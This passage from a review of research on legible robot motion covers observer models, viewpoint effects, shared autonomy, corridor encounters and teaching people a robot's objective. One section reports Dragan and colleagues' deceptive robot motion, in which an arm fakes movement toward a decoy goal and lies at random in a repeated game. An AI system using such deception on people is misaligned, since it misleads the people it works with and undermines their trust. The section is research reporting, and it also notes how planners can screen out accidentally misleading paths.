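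The results for a simulated robot arm, based on 278 responses from two viewpoints, are less encouraging. People identified the goal correctly 44% of the time when the arm's movement was adapted to their viewpoint and 20% of the time when it was not. In the two-bottle scene that Nikolaidis and colleagues illustrate, chance would be 50%. The adapted movement was a large improvement but still did not show people where the arm was going, and the unadapted movement seems to have misled them. Exaggerating a movement for the wrong viewpoint can be worse than not signaling at all. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest also using the robot's head and torso for such viewpoints.

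### Learning from data instead of assuming a cost

If people disagree about what an efficient reach looks like, the robot could learn what each person expects. Dragan and Srinivasa propose having the observer demonstrate some movements, so the robot can infer a cost function from them by inverse reinforcement learning. This is hard to do for arms with many joints. They also tried showing people a robot's movements to teach them what to expect. This helped somewhat when the movements were fairly natural, but much less when they were not.

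Other researchers do without the cost function. Some train a supervised observer model, which learns from examples to predict which goal a person will infer from the start of a movement, and the robot can use these predictions instead. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries out movements and keeps those that raise a legibility score. Learned observer models can capture habits that formulas leave out, but their accuracy depends on the people and scenes in the data.

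Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* that most methods produce only the most legible path they can find. A robot that has to move quickly might need to be only a little clearer than usual. Their system has a legibility setting that runs from −1, for the most ambiguous movement, to 1, for the most legible. It generates paths with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a path is left.

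To train the system, Shi and colleagues generated many curved paths to each goal and scored them with a simplified observer model. In this model, a position counts as stronger evidence for a goal the closer it is to that goal, following a bell curve, and early positions count more. They ranked the paths for each goal by score and converted the ranks to numbers between −1 and 1. One diffusion model learned to draw a path for a requested number, and another learned to turn the path into robot actions.

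In simulations where a robot arm reached for one of two blocks, it always reached the right one. As the dial went up, the arm's movements became steadily more legible, as measured with the simplified observer model. With the dial at 1, the system did about as well as Legibility Diffuser, an earlier method that makes only highly legible movements. On a measure of how far the arm stays from the wrong block early on, the new system scored 3.88 for one of the blocks in the three-dimensional task, compared with 3.85 for Legibility Diffuser and 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion model.

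The results show that the system can reach a requested score, but no people took part, so they don't show whether anyone would understand the motion. The measure of distance has the same flaw that led to runaway exaggeration, since an arm could score well just by moving away from the wrong block. Shi and colleagues kept the curves of the training paths within bounds, which probably prevents this in practice and so partly replaces a trust region. They call 0, the middle of the dial, the most predictable setting, but it is only the middle rank in their collection, and the ranking doesn't ensure that the path there is the most direct one.

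### The same mathematics can fake a goal

A robot that can compute which movement reveals its goal can also compute one that hides it. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) used the same goal probability but made it as low as possible for the true goal. With two goals, this amounts to reversing a sign in what the robot optimises. The arm bends towards the wrong bottle, as it would to make that goal clear, then swerves to the correct one at the end. The robot can also stay ambiguous by keeping the two probabilities as equal as possible, or alternate between suggesting one goal and the other.

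People come up with these tricks on their own. When six volunteers designed deceptive paths for a dot, they exaggerated towards the wrong goal in about two thirds of cases. In a comparison with 313 participants, this strategy fooled the most people, followed by the ambiguous path and then the switching path.

The deception also worked with a real arm. In a test with 120 people, the deceptive reach misled far more viewers than a direct one. The misled viewers reasoned from the principle of rational action, remarking that the movement would be inefficient if the robot wanted the other bottle. Even when the arm began to turn away from the decoy, some explained the turn innocently, for instance by saying that the arm was adjusting its angle.

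Twelve other people played a game in which they had to grab the bottle the robot was going for. After it tricked them, they rated it as a better opponent but trusted it less. Seven thought the deception was intentional, but five did not, and three of those five attributed the movement to the way the arm was built. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the split suggests that a robot can mislead someone without their suspecting it.

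Legible motion is weaker evidence if the robot might be faking. The bend in the worked example raises the probability of the right cup to 0.77 only if the observer assumes that the robot is moving to make its goal clear. If the observer thinks there is a one in four chance that it is faking, the same bend raises the probability to only about 0.63. If they think the chance is one in two, the bend gives them no evidence about the goal. Dragan and colleagues arrive at the same proportion using game theory. In a repeated game with two goals, where the robot wins whenever the person guesses wrong, its best strategy is to lie half the time, at random. If it always lied, the person would soon learn to pick the other goal. Consistent with this, they found that the trick that works best once stops working when the robot repeats it.

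People who work alongside a robot have some protection against deceptive movements, because each reach ends at the real goal and they can compare that goal with the one the start of the movement suggested. After a few dozen reaches, they have good grounds to trust the robot's signals or ignore them. A visitor who meets the robot once has no such record and has to rely on whoever programmed it. Even well-meaning designers may make a robot deceptive, for example in a game or to get a physiotherapy patient to push harder.

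Most misleading movements are probably accidents, like the arm that exaggerated its motion for the wrong viewpoint. The mathematics of deception can help designers avoid them. Before the robot moves, its software can check whether the planned path would make an observer favour the wrong goal, and choose another path if it would.

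## Does legible motion help people who work beside a robot or walk past it?

Viewers in the video experiments only had to guess where the arm was going. Someone who works beside a robot also has their own job to do, and an earlier guess helps only if it lets them do that job better. A pedestrian has even less freedom to watch, because they have to get past a robot that is coming towards them.

### Filling tea orders with a robot arm

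*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 18 people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant collected the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. Participants had to use the movement of the robot's arm to work out which cup it was fetching, because the robot didn't announce its choice.

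Everyone did the task three times, once each with legible, predictable and purely functional robot motion. Functional motion only has to reach the cup without hitting anything. The planner finds it by trying random arm positions until a chain of them connects the start to the cup, so the arm may twist and turn. The researchers generated several functional paths for each reach and used the one with the lowest legibility score. The experiment therefore tested functional motion near its least legible.

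Only the third of the four orders in each round was a real test of legible motion. In that order, two cups stood close together at the back of the table. In the first, the cups stood far apart, so a direct reach soon revealed the goal. In the second and fourth, participants already knew which cup came next.

On this third order, participants identified the cup in 33% less time when the reach was legible than when it was predictable, and 17 of the 18 were faster. They took longest by far when the motion was functional. On the first order, legible and predictable reaches worked equally well.

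The head start mostly disappeared by the end of the order. The time until the last ingredient touched the tray was shorter with legible motion for 15 of the 18 participants, but the average difference from predictable motion was not significant. In the video recordings, some participants picked the correct cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the arm to check, which may have been one reason. The robot also generally took longer over its part than the person did, so a faster participant would often have had to wait for it. Because the researchers gave all the reaches the same duration, the experiment didn't measure how much time a longer, legible path would add.

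People's opinions were similarly mixed. Participants favoured legible motion over predictable motion when asked which version was fastest, which was easiest and which they preferred, and 12 of the 18 liked it best. But their ratings of fluency, trust, safety and capability did not differ significantly between the two. Functional motion scored worst on every scale. With only 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage for legible motion.

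Participants also tended to rate the legible reach as *more* predictable than the direct one, and some called the direct reach "inefficient". Dragan and colleagues suspected that participants were rationalising, and that the legible reach seemed expected in hindsight because it had made their work easier. They showed videos of the reaches to 16 people who had no task to do, and these viewers chose the direct reach as the expected one about 70% of the time. Workers' answers about whether a robot moves predictably may therefore reflect how easy it is to work with.

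A person who fills tea orders with the same robot all day will get used to how it moves. Dragan expects this to reduce the need for legible motion but not remove it, because some direct reaches stay ambiguous however well someone knows the robot. People exaggerate their movements when they work together, even though they already know how other people move.

A signal must also come early enough for people to act on it. Keenan and Dessing (2025), in *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, had people take a small peg from a robot arm in virtual reality. One experiment, with 24 participants, varied how early the arm's movement showed the angle at which the person would have to pick up the peg, and people did better when they could see this earlier. Smooth changes of speed also helped, apparently because the arm slowed down gently just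 before the handover. The legibility score gives this last stretch very little weight, so a robot that hands things to people needs to optimise for more than helping them guess early.

### Why "destination" fails in a corridor

When a robot rolls towards someone down a corridor, the person can tell that it is going to the other end, but wants to know on which side it will pass them. The legibility formula can't help with this if its list of possible goals contains only the two ends of the corridor. Driving straight ahead already makes one end near certain and the other very unlikely, so the most predictable path is also the most legible one, and exaggerating the motion would not make the goal clearer.

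Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested what happens when the robot signals something else. They built a corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long in their laboratory, and 45 people walked back and forth in it to put coloured stickers on a pad at each end. A wheeled robot always travelled the opposite way, so each crossing led to a head-on encounter. Every participant met five versions of the robot's software, all built on the same planner:

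- **Destination:** the robot made clear which end of the corridor it was heading for.
- **Fixed side:** the planner placed an artificial subgoal to the left and another to the right of the corridor's end. The robot steered towards one of them, which the researchers had assigned at random.
- **Adaptive side:** the subgoals were the same, but the robot predicted from the person's walking which side they would take and chose the other.
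- **Social Momentum:** two walkers who pass each other also turn around each other, clockwise or anticlockwise. The robot favoured movements that strengthened whichever direction was already emerging.
- **No signal:** the robot avoided collisions and otherwise just drove to its destination.

The researchers tracked how abruptly people changed speed and had them rate the robot after each trial. In a later, exploratory analysis, they also calculated at each moment how close the person and the robot would come if neither changed course. They counted the conflict as resolved once this distance stayed above 0.8 metres.

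| Version | Competence (out of 9) | Discomfort (out of 9) | Conflict resolved before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

People walked at about 1.1 metres per second and the robot moved at no more than 0.33. At those speeds, a person and the robot using Social Momentum had settled how to pass each other when they were still a little over 2 metres apart. When the robot instead signalled its destination, they settled it almost as they met.

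Signalling the destination was in some ways worse than not signalling at all. The robot was rewarded for heading clearly towards the end of the corridor, which favoured the middle line, so the person had to do even more of the avoiding. Participants complained that it "ignored my location". All three versions that signalled a side led to significantly smoother walking than the destination version or no signal, but only the two that adapted to the person earned higher ratings for competence. One participant said the fixed version "didn't adapt to my walking style".

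These results leave open whether people understood the robot any sooner. A robot that moves aside early shows which way it will pass and also clears the way, and either could make walking smoother. The time at which the conflict is resolved can't separate the two, because it depends on the robot's course as well as the person's. Even someone who had learned nothing from the robot's movement would get an earlier resolution if it simply got out of their way. When participants rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot wanted to go, their answers didn't differ significantly between the versions. (The question may have been a poor one for a corridor, where everyone knows where the robot is going.)

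Goyal and colleagues ruled out a simpler explanation, that the better versions merely kept to the customary side. People and robot passed on the same side in 69% of encounters overall, in 81% with the destination version, and in 51% with the fixed version, which chose a side at random. Yet the fixed version resolved conflicts more than a second earlier than the destination version.

### Pedestrians with their minds elsewhere

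In the model, inattention is a single number, λ, which divides every cost before the observer compares the possible goals. The larger λ is, the less a wasteful movement counts as evidence, and a completely distracted person would consider all the goals equally likely. In the earlier example with two cups, a one-unit detour raised the probability of the right cup to 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the straight reach. With λ at 2 instead of 1, those probabilities fall to 0.64 and 0.60. The distracted observer learns less from either reach, and the detour loses almost half its advantage.

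To see whether this happens to real people, Goyal and colleagues had another 45 participants walk the same corridor. This time the participants listened to a spoken passage through earbuds as they walked and answered multiple-choice questions about it on a phone. They met three versions of the robot: Social Momentum, the adaptive side and no signal.

The distraction roughly doubled the mental demand participants reported, compared with the first study, and slowed their average walking speed from 1.11 to 0.96 metres per second. But they still changed speed less abruptly around Social Momentum than around the robot that gave no signal. They also settled how to pass earlier, at 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum and 1.78 with the adaptive side, compared with 0.81 with no signal.

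Their ratings, however, no longer differed significantly between the versions. When Goyal and colleagues tested directly whether distraction changed the effect of any version on any measure, they found no evidence that it did. The ratings alone don't show that distracted people fail to appreciate legible motion, because a significant difference in one group and none in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. The paper's title therefore suggests more about distraction than its main test supports.

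The researchers had expected legible motion to help distracted people more, and they found a faint sign of this among fast walkers. When people were distracted, Social Momentum's advantage in smoothness was about twice as large at the higher walking speeds as at the lower ones. This came from an exploratory analysis in which the overall interaction was not significant, so it is only a reason to run another experiment.

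The test was also easy. The robot was slow, and 91% of the participants answered all the questions correctly, so they probably had attention to spare. Someone who is typing a message and never looks up gets no information from a robot's path. A robot that gives way is safer for that person than one that relies on people noticing its movement.

### Showing a user which goal the robot has inferred

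Unlike the robots discussed so far, a robot with shared autonomy helps a person reach their own goal. The person steers a robot arm with a joystick while software estimates what they are reaching for and helps them get there. Such systems are meant mainly for people with motor impairments, who find it tiring to steer the whole way. The user can't see the software's estimate, so if a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction and the arm moves straight ahead, they can't tell which one it is going for. They have to keep steering in case it is the wrong one.

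Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, use movement to reveal the estimate, which roboticists call the robot's belief. The software can't plan a whole path in advance, because the user may push the joystick anywhere at any time. So it chooses one small movement at a time, 30 times a second:

1. It updates the probability of each object with Bayes' rule, based on the user's latest joystick input.
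2. It takes the most probable object as the inferred goal and considers a set of directions in a cone around the straight line to it.
3. For each direction, it calculates how likely a user would be to move that way if they wanted the inferred goal, and how likely if they wanted the most easily confused alternative. The legibility of the movement is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities.
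4. It picks the direction with the highest sum of legibility, multiplied by a weight, and progress towards the goal.

The arm helps as usual when the weight is zero, but a larger weight makes it swing away from the cup on its way to the tissue. If the user sees it swing towards the cup instead, they can correct it before it has gone far.

The division of control is meant to show how confident the robot is. The arm's movement is a blend of what the user and the software ask for:

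user's share = 0.6 − 0.4 × confidence × nearness

Here, confidence rises from 0 to 1 as the probability of the inferred goal goes from 0.6 to 1, and nearness rises from 0 to 1 as the arm approaches that goal. The user keeps 60% of the control when either score is low, but only 20% when both are high, and then they feel the arm take over. If they let go of the joystick, the robot takes full control.

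The robot's share of control is a rather unclear sign of its confidence. It grows with nearness as well as confidence, so a user who feels the arm take over can't tell which of the two has changed. If the user lets go, the robot finishes the movement even when its estimate is little better than a guess.

Liu and colleagues first tested the system with 20 people who steered a dot on a screen towards one of two neighbouring targets. Halfway through each attempt, the program paused for them to say whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred.

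| Weight on legibility | Felt understood | Named the inferred target correctly | Intuitiveness (out of 10) | Collaboration (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.35 | 6.95 |

With ordinary assistance, people were barely better than chance at naming the target. Even a medium weight on legibility nearly eliminated this problem. Doubling the weight made the movement seem more intuitive but did not improve collaboration, and some participants found the robot overly assertive. Exaggeration has a similar limit in robot arms, where the clearest possible movement is also not the best one to work with.

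Another 15 people steered a real arm towards one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance raised the ratings for intuitiveness from 5.1 to 8.3 and for collaboration from 5.3 to 8.2. Average pressure on the joystick fell by 27%, but each reach took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9), so total effort per reach fell by only about 18%. The saved effort is probably still worth the extra time for someone who tires easily, though Liu and colleagues don't report that any of their participants had a motor impairment.

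Both tests provide good evidence that movement can show people which goal the software has inferred. They provide no evidence that the division of control shows how confident the software is, because every condition used the same rule for sharing control and nobody asked participants how sure the robot seemed.

Liu and colleagues also point out that they didn't test what happens when the software is confident and wrong. Under the rule above, the user might have only 20% of the control just when they need to stop the arm. If they pushed the joystick fully backwards while the software drove forwards at the same speed, the arm would still move towards the wrong object at 60% of that speed until their input changed the software's estimate. Clear movement helps the user spot the error, but they need enough control to correct it.

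### Crowded tables and robots with a record

Most of these experiments gave the robot two candidate goals, which suits legible motion. Legible motion is harder on a crowded table, where a path that bends away from one object usually bends towards another. A robot signalling which side of a corridor it will take avoids this problem because there are only two sides.

Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, had 40 people watch a real robot arm reach for one of 5 objects in a row or one of 20 in a jumble. The arm moved in sections, and after each one people ranked their five best guesses at the target. The study compared an established legible planner, which keeps the hand high until it is above the target, with a new one, which steers the hand as if the target attracted it and every other object pushed it away. The two did about equally well with 5 objects, but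 the new planner was significantly more legible with 20. Results from a tidy table may therefore be a poor guide to which method to use in a real workshop. Both planners aimed at legibility, so the experiment doesn't show whether either was better than a direct reach. Dragan notes that legible motion has little advantage over predictable motion once a scene becomes complex enough. She suggests that the robot could instead pick things up in an order that makes each reach as clear as possible.

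The observer model also assumes that people judge a movement only by how efficient it is for each goal. People who have watched a robot for a while also know how often it makes mistakes, and this affects how they respond even to movements they can read easily. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised an arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes, and pushed it onto the right course whenever they saw fit. Depending on the group, the arm was set to succeed in 75% or 25% of its 64 attempts, and its movements were legible, predictable or misleading.

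When movements were legible or predictable, people were more sensitive to deviations by the good robot than by the bad one, although the researchers had expected them to give the better robot more leeway. People also tended to correct the good robot when it didn't need it and to let the bad robot's mistakes pass. Perhaps they held a capable robot to a higher standard and gave up on one that failed most of the time. With only 10 people in each of the six groups, the details are uncertain, but legible motion evidently doesn't guarantee that a supervisor will step in, and people may ignore clearly visible mistakes by the robot that most needs correcting.

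## How can a robot teach people what it is optimising for?

People who watch a robot for a while learn how often it makes mistakes and also start to see its objective. The objective becomes clear only slowly, because most ordinary situations reveal little about it. Huang and colleagues proposed a short training phase before people ride in a self-driving car. Software picks a few traffic scenes that reveal the car's objective and shows people how the car drives in each. Computer scientists call this algorithmic teaching, which means using a model of the learner to choose the examples that best lead the learner to the right conclusion.

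### Picking scenes for a passenger

The simulated car scores each path with a weighted sum of five features: how close it comes to another car, how hard it accelerates or brakes, how much its speed differs from its starting speed, how much it turns and how far it is from its goal. The method assumes that passengers know the features but not the weights, and that the car always takes the path with the highest score.

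Every candidate set of weights therefore predicts a path for every scene. A scene is useful for teaching if the wrong candidates predict paths unlike the one the car really takes. The software picks scenes like this:

1. For each scene, it works out the car's real path and the path that each of many other candidates would produce.
2. It uses its model of the passenger to predict how probable the real weights would seem after this scene.
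3. It shows the scene that makes them most probable.
4. It repeats this, taking into account what the passenger has already seen, and stops after ten scenes or when no scene would help.

This method is greedy because it looks for the best next scene rather than the best set of scenes. It is provably close to optimal for a passenger who starts with all candidates equally likely and only ever rules candidates out. For such a passenger, a scene rules out the same candidates whenever it appears, so it can never be worth more later in the sequence than earlier.

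The car drives as it always would, and only the choice of scene is for the passenger's benefit. A robot arm that bends its path to be legible, by contrast, exaggerates its motion, as human teachers often do. In Dragan's example of a simple map with two equally good prizes, an expert heads straight for the nearest one, but a teacher visits both so that the learner knows about the second. If a car taught this way, passengers would see driving that they would never get on a real journey.

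### Three possible drivers

Suppose the car is an assertive driver, but its passenger thinks it is equally likely to be assertive, moderate or cautious. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) All three kinds of driver would behave identically on an empty road, so the passenger would still give each a probability of 1/3 however long they watched.

Then the car merges in front of another car. The moderate driver would also have merged in front but left a bigger gap, so its path is a distance of 1 from the path the passenger saw. The cautious driver would have merged behind, so its path is a distance of 3 from the path the passenger saw.

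A passenger who reasons exactly would rule out every driver whose best path differs at all from the observed one, leaving only the assertive driver. Huang and colleagues doubted that real people can do this, so they also modelled passengers who reason less exactly. In the models with a "deterministic" effect, the passenger keeps every driver whose best path is within some distance τ of the observed one and rules out the rest. In those with a "probabilistic" effect, the passenger multiplies each driver's probability by exp(−λ × distance), so no driver is ruled out completely. A larger λ lowers the probability more for the same distance.

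They also tried several ways of measuring the distance. One, which they call Euclidean, is the average gap between the two paths from moment to moment. Another is the difference in reward, which is how much worse the observed path scores than the candidate's best path under the candidate's weights. A third depends only on strategy. It is zero if both paths merge in front and infinite if one merges in front and the other behind.

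| How the passenger reasons | Assertive | Moderate | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deterministic, with τ = 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| By strategy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Probabilistic, with λ = 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

In the last row, distances of 0, 1 and 3 give weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.05, which the passenger scales so that they add up to one (apart from rounding).

The software now has to choose a second scene, and the best choice depends on what the passenger still doesn't know. In one scene, the moderate and cautious drivers would both take paths at a distance of 2 from the assertive driver's. In another, the cautious driver's path would be at a distance of 6, but the moderate driver would drive just like the assertive one. For the probabilistic passenger, the first of these raises the probability of the assertive driver from 0.71 to 0.95. The other raises it only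 to 0.73, because the passenger had already almost ruled out the cautious driver.

### What people learned from the scenes

Huang and colleagues tested the method with 21,216 simulated scenes of a robot car and one other car on a three-lane highway. In some scenes, the robot car had to merge and could go in front of the other car or behind it. In others, it came up behind the other car and could follow or overtake, or the other car tailgated it and it could move over or speed up. In the remaining scenes, the other car made no difference.

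The model of exact inference picked just one scene, in which every wrong candidate's path differed at least slightly from the real one.

The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept data from 161 after removing those who could not name the car's two possible goals. Each person watched scenes chosen for one of the models. They then saw six new scenes with four possible paths in each, picked the path that best matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence. Their score was their confidence if they were right and the negative of their confidence if they were wrong.

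People did best with the scenes chosen for a passenger who measures Euclidean distance and rules out candidate objectives, scoring significantly higher than those who saw the scene chosen using exact inference (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference, and the researchers singled out the best one after seeing the scores, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence. The advantage doesn't seem to come from showing more scenes, because the number of scenes had almost no correlation with the scores. The models may also have room to improve, because Huang and colleagues chose τ and λ so that a simulated learner would benefit from several scenes, and did not fit them to real people.

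To test whether choosing scenes works better than just letting people watch the car, the researchers showed eight random scenes to another 33 people and kept data from 28. They generated 1,000 random sequences and used the one with median informativeness, so that the comparison did not depend on a lucky draw. People scored higher after seeing the best model's scenes than after seeing random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The scenes chosen using exact inference seemed to do worse than the random ones.

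### Showing both sides of a trade-off

People also made a mistake that the models did not predict. Those who had seen the car use only one strategy in a type of situation were worse at anticipating the opposite strategy than people who had seen neither. If they had only watched the car cut in, they expected it to cut in every time.

The three drivers show why the method misses this. Suppose a fast car is so close that all three would brake and merge behind it. Every distance is zero, so the scene doesn't change the probabilities and the software wouldn't select it. But a passenger who has only seen their own car cut in may need this scene to learn that it sometimes gives way.

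Huang and colleagues therefore added a bonus for coverage. Once another scene would barely raise the probability of the real weights, the software adds scenes until the car has shown every strategy, picking the most informative scene for each. They tested this with 63 more recruits and analysed 53. People who saw the best model's scenes plus coverage scored significantly higher than those who had seen random scenes without coverage (p = 0.049). Adding coverage to random scenes did not significantly raise scores (p = 0.159).

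This is weak evidence that teaching beats watching. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and a correction would push 0.049 over the usual threshold of 0.05. Their test of coverage itself is also inconsistent as printed. It gives F(1,107) = 1.82 with p = 0.07, but that F corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18. (If 1.82 is really a t-value, then 0.07 is right, so this may be a misprint.)

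The evidence better supports the idea that people need to see both strategies. Across all conditions, people's performance on a type of scene correlated strongly (r = 0.83) with the number of helpful examples they had seen, with examples of only the opposite strategy counted as negative. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly copy what they have seen, or may first guess the manoeuvre and only then think about the details. In either case, a manufacturer who shows passengers a bold merge should also show them one where the car gives way.

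### Why not just tell people the weights?

A list of weights would take less time than a set of driving scenes. But the simulated car's own weights show how confusing such a list can be:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the other car | −64 |
| Acceleration and braking | −0.1 |
| Departure from starting speed | −1 |
| Turning | −0.1 |
| Distance from goal | −0.5 |

Huang and colleagues chose these weights for a car that is "not overly cautious", but a passenger would probably take the −64 to mean that the car is extremely cautious around other cars. The other four features were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, while closeness was left on a different scale, so its weight can't be compared with the rest. Even if every feature were on the same scale, the passenger would have to work out in their head which path scores highest.

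A robot can explain its reward directly by describing its objective in numbers or words. Research on these explanations includes Sanneman and Shah's *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations* (2022). Narayan's *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2025) reports that researchers have found raw rewards and costs overwhelming for people when the robot's behaviour is complex. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) cites a study by Sukkerd and colleagues which suggests that people understand a robot better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

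Explanations in words may be most useful for introducing the features, since teaching with scenes relies on people already knowing them. Passengers would know what to look for if they were told, "This car considers its distance from other cars and how sharply it brakes."

### Choosing examples that contradict expectations

People learn from a demonstration when it differs from what they expected. Lee and colleagues built their method on this idea. Their example is a delivery robot that loses 1 point for every move and 3 for crossing mud, and gains 3.5 for recharging its battery. The learner knows that moves, mud and recharging affect the score, but not by how much.

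First, the robot goes round a patch of mud, which takes two extra moves. A learner who expected it to go straight through can conclude that mud is at least as bad as two extra moves. But this learner might then expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour. So the next demonstration has more mud, and going round it would take four extra moves. This time the robot goes straight through, and the learner can conclude that mud is no worse than four extra moves.

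Each of these conclusions follows from one inequality:

w · (features of the robot's path − features of the expected path) ≥ 0

Here w is the weights. The inequality holds because the robot would have taken the expected path if that path had scored higher. With m as the weight on mud, the detour gives m ≤ −2 and the crossing gives m ≥ −4. The true value, −3, lies between these bounds.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning compares the robot's path with alternatives in which the robot takes one wrong action and then behaves perfectly again. Some of these alternatives would never occur to a person, such as carefully avoiding one patch of mud and then driving through the next. Lee and colleagues instead sample sets of weights that the learner might currently believe in and work out which path the learner would expect under each set. Their software then picks the demonstration that rules out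 the largest share of those beliefs.

In an online experiment with 216 people, three simulated robots each gave five or seven demonstrations, and participants then predicted the robots' paths in new scenes. With the new method, participants got more of the hard tests right than with an older method (44% compared with 37%), but fewer of the easy ones (83% compared with 90%). The new method made no significant difference overall and took more mental effort.

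The loss on easy tests came from people who had to learn about all the features at once. They got only 75% of the easy tests right. Another group saw the same kind of surprising demonstrations but learned about the features gradually, for example mud and moves before recharging. This group got 91% right, about the same as with the older method. Surprising demonstrations seem to be useful once people know the basics, but they can confuse beginners.

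The experiment also produced a way to predict which scenes people will find hard. Lee and colleagues considered all the weights a learner might believe the robot uses, and estimated what share of them would lead to the correct path. People got 86% of the tests right when this share was large and 40% when it was small. A manufacturer could use this estimate to find the situations where a robot's behaviour is most likely to surprise its users.

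### Testing the learner along the way

A fixed set of demonstrations can't be adjusted when a learner misunderstands one of them. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added tests so that the robot could detect what people had missed. After each short lesson, learners predict the robot's path in a new scene. If they get it wrong, they see the right answer and a simpler demonstration of the same point, then take further tests until they get one right.

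Meanwhile, the software keeps a large collection of guesses about what the learner believes, which engineers call a particle filter. A guess that conflicts with a demonstration loses weight, because the learner has probably dropped that belief. A wrong test answer is evidence that the learner holds a mistaken belief after all, so the software shifts weight to guesses that fit the answer. It then uses the updated guesses to choose the next demonstration.

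The researchers recruited 206 people to learn about two simulated robots. They measured regret, which is how much worse a person's predicted path would score than the robot's own. Average regret was 43% lower with the full method (0.24) than with demonstrations chosen in advance (0.42). The researchers kept the median number of demonstrations and tests the same, so the improvement did not come from longer lessons. Most of the improvement came from the harder of the two robots, which could save effort by first fetching a skateboard.

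A third group took tests and saw the right answers but got no extra demonstrations. Their regret of 0.29 did not differ significantly from either of the other groups', so it is unclear how much the extra demonstrations add. But for the skateboard robot, this group rated the lessons as less usable than the group that took no tests did. Several people wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

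People in all three groups rated their understanding of the robot about the same, even though some had learned more. A manufacturer who relies on a customer survey to choose between training methods could easily miss the better one.

Narayan tried to improve the tests. Mathematics teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong solution and ask them to explain and correct it, which seems to help them remember the lesson. One group of Narayan's participants did the same with wrong robot paths, which came from the most common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data. A second group explained their own predictions, and a control group only made predictions. Of the 39 participants, 30 came back a day or so later for another test.

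The data don't establish the thesis abstract's claim that correcting errors and explaining one's reasoning improved retention. The two groups that used these methods got slightly more answers right on the second day and the control group got slightly fewer, but the differences were not significant. None of the six hypotheses was supported. With as few as eight people left in one group, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

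The written explanations are more informative. Most of the 25 people who wrote them usually reasoned about costs and trade-offs, as inverse reinforcement learning assumes. Only two mainly copied what they had seen. Those who reasoned about costs tended to predict the robot better. This fits Huang and Lee's models of the learner. However, people who write down their reasons may think about costs more than a passenger who is only watching.

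### Questions that show what a robot has learned

The robots described so far all start with a complete objective. A household robot may have to learn its objective from its owner, for example by showing two ways of putting away the dishes and asking which is better. The owner then needs to know how much the robot has understood. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey point out in *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) that people draw conclusions about this from the robot's questions.

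Suppose the robot has learned to stack the dishes but doesn't know how high to carry them. The most efficient question might be whether the owner prefers a low path that ends with a neat stack or a high path that leaves the dishes scattered. The robot learns a lot about height from the answer, but the owner will think it still hasn't learned to stack.

Habibian and colleagues summarise what the robot has learned as two numbers per feature: the average value that its behaviour would have, and how much that value would vary because the robot is unsure. They assume that people expect a question to look like this summary:

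P(question | what the robot has learned) ∝ exp(−‖question − summary‖²)

The formula also summarises the question by the average and spread of each feature. Suppose the robot's paths would have a stacking error of 0 with no spread, and a height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. A question that shows two neat stacks, carried at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, matches these values exactly and gets a weight of 1. If one of those paths has a stacking error of 1 instead, the weight falls to about 0.61. An owner who sees the second question is therefore more likely to believe that stacking is still a problem.

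A question can match the summary perfectly and still be useless to the robot. If one path starts low and ends high and the other does the reverse, both have the same average height, so the owner's choice doesn't show which height they prefer. The robot therefore picks the question that maximises the sum of the information it expects to gain and the probability that the owner will correctly understand what it has learned. As the robot learns more, it gains less from each answer, so its questions gradually turn into demonstrations of what it knows.

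In an online test, 50 people watched a robot arm's questions and judged which of three preferences it was still unsure about. On average, they judged correctly, whether the robot was unsure about one preference or two. But the test used only questions chosen to reveal what the robot had learned, so it doesn't show that other questions would have misled people. Habibian and colleagues compared the different kinds of question in simulations, where the combined approach kept people informed without slowing the robot's learning. The simulations favour the method because the simulated people reasoned exactly as the formula assumes. The researchers report the same pattern from in-person studies.

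### Showing the moments that matter

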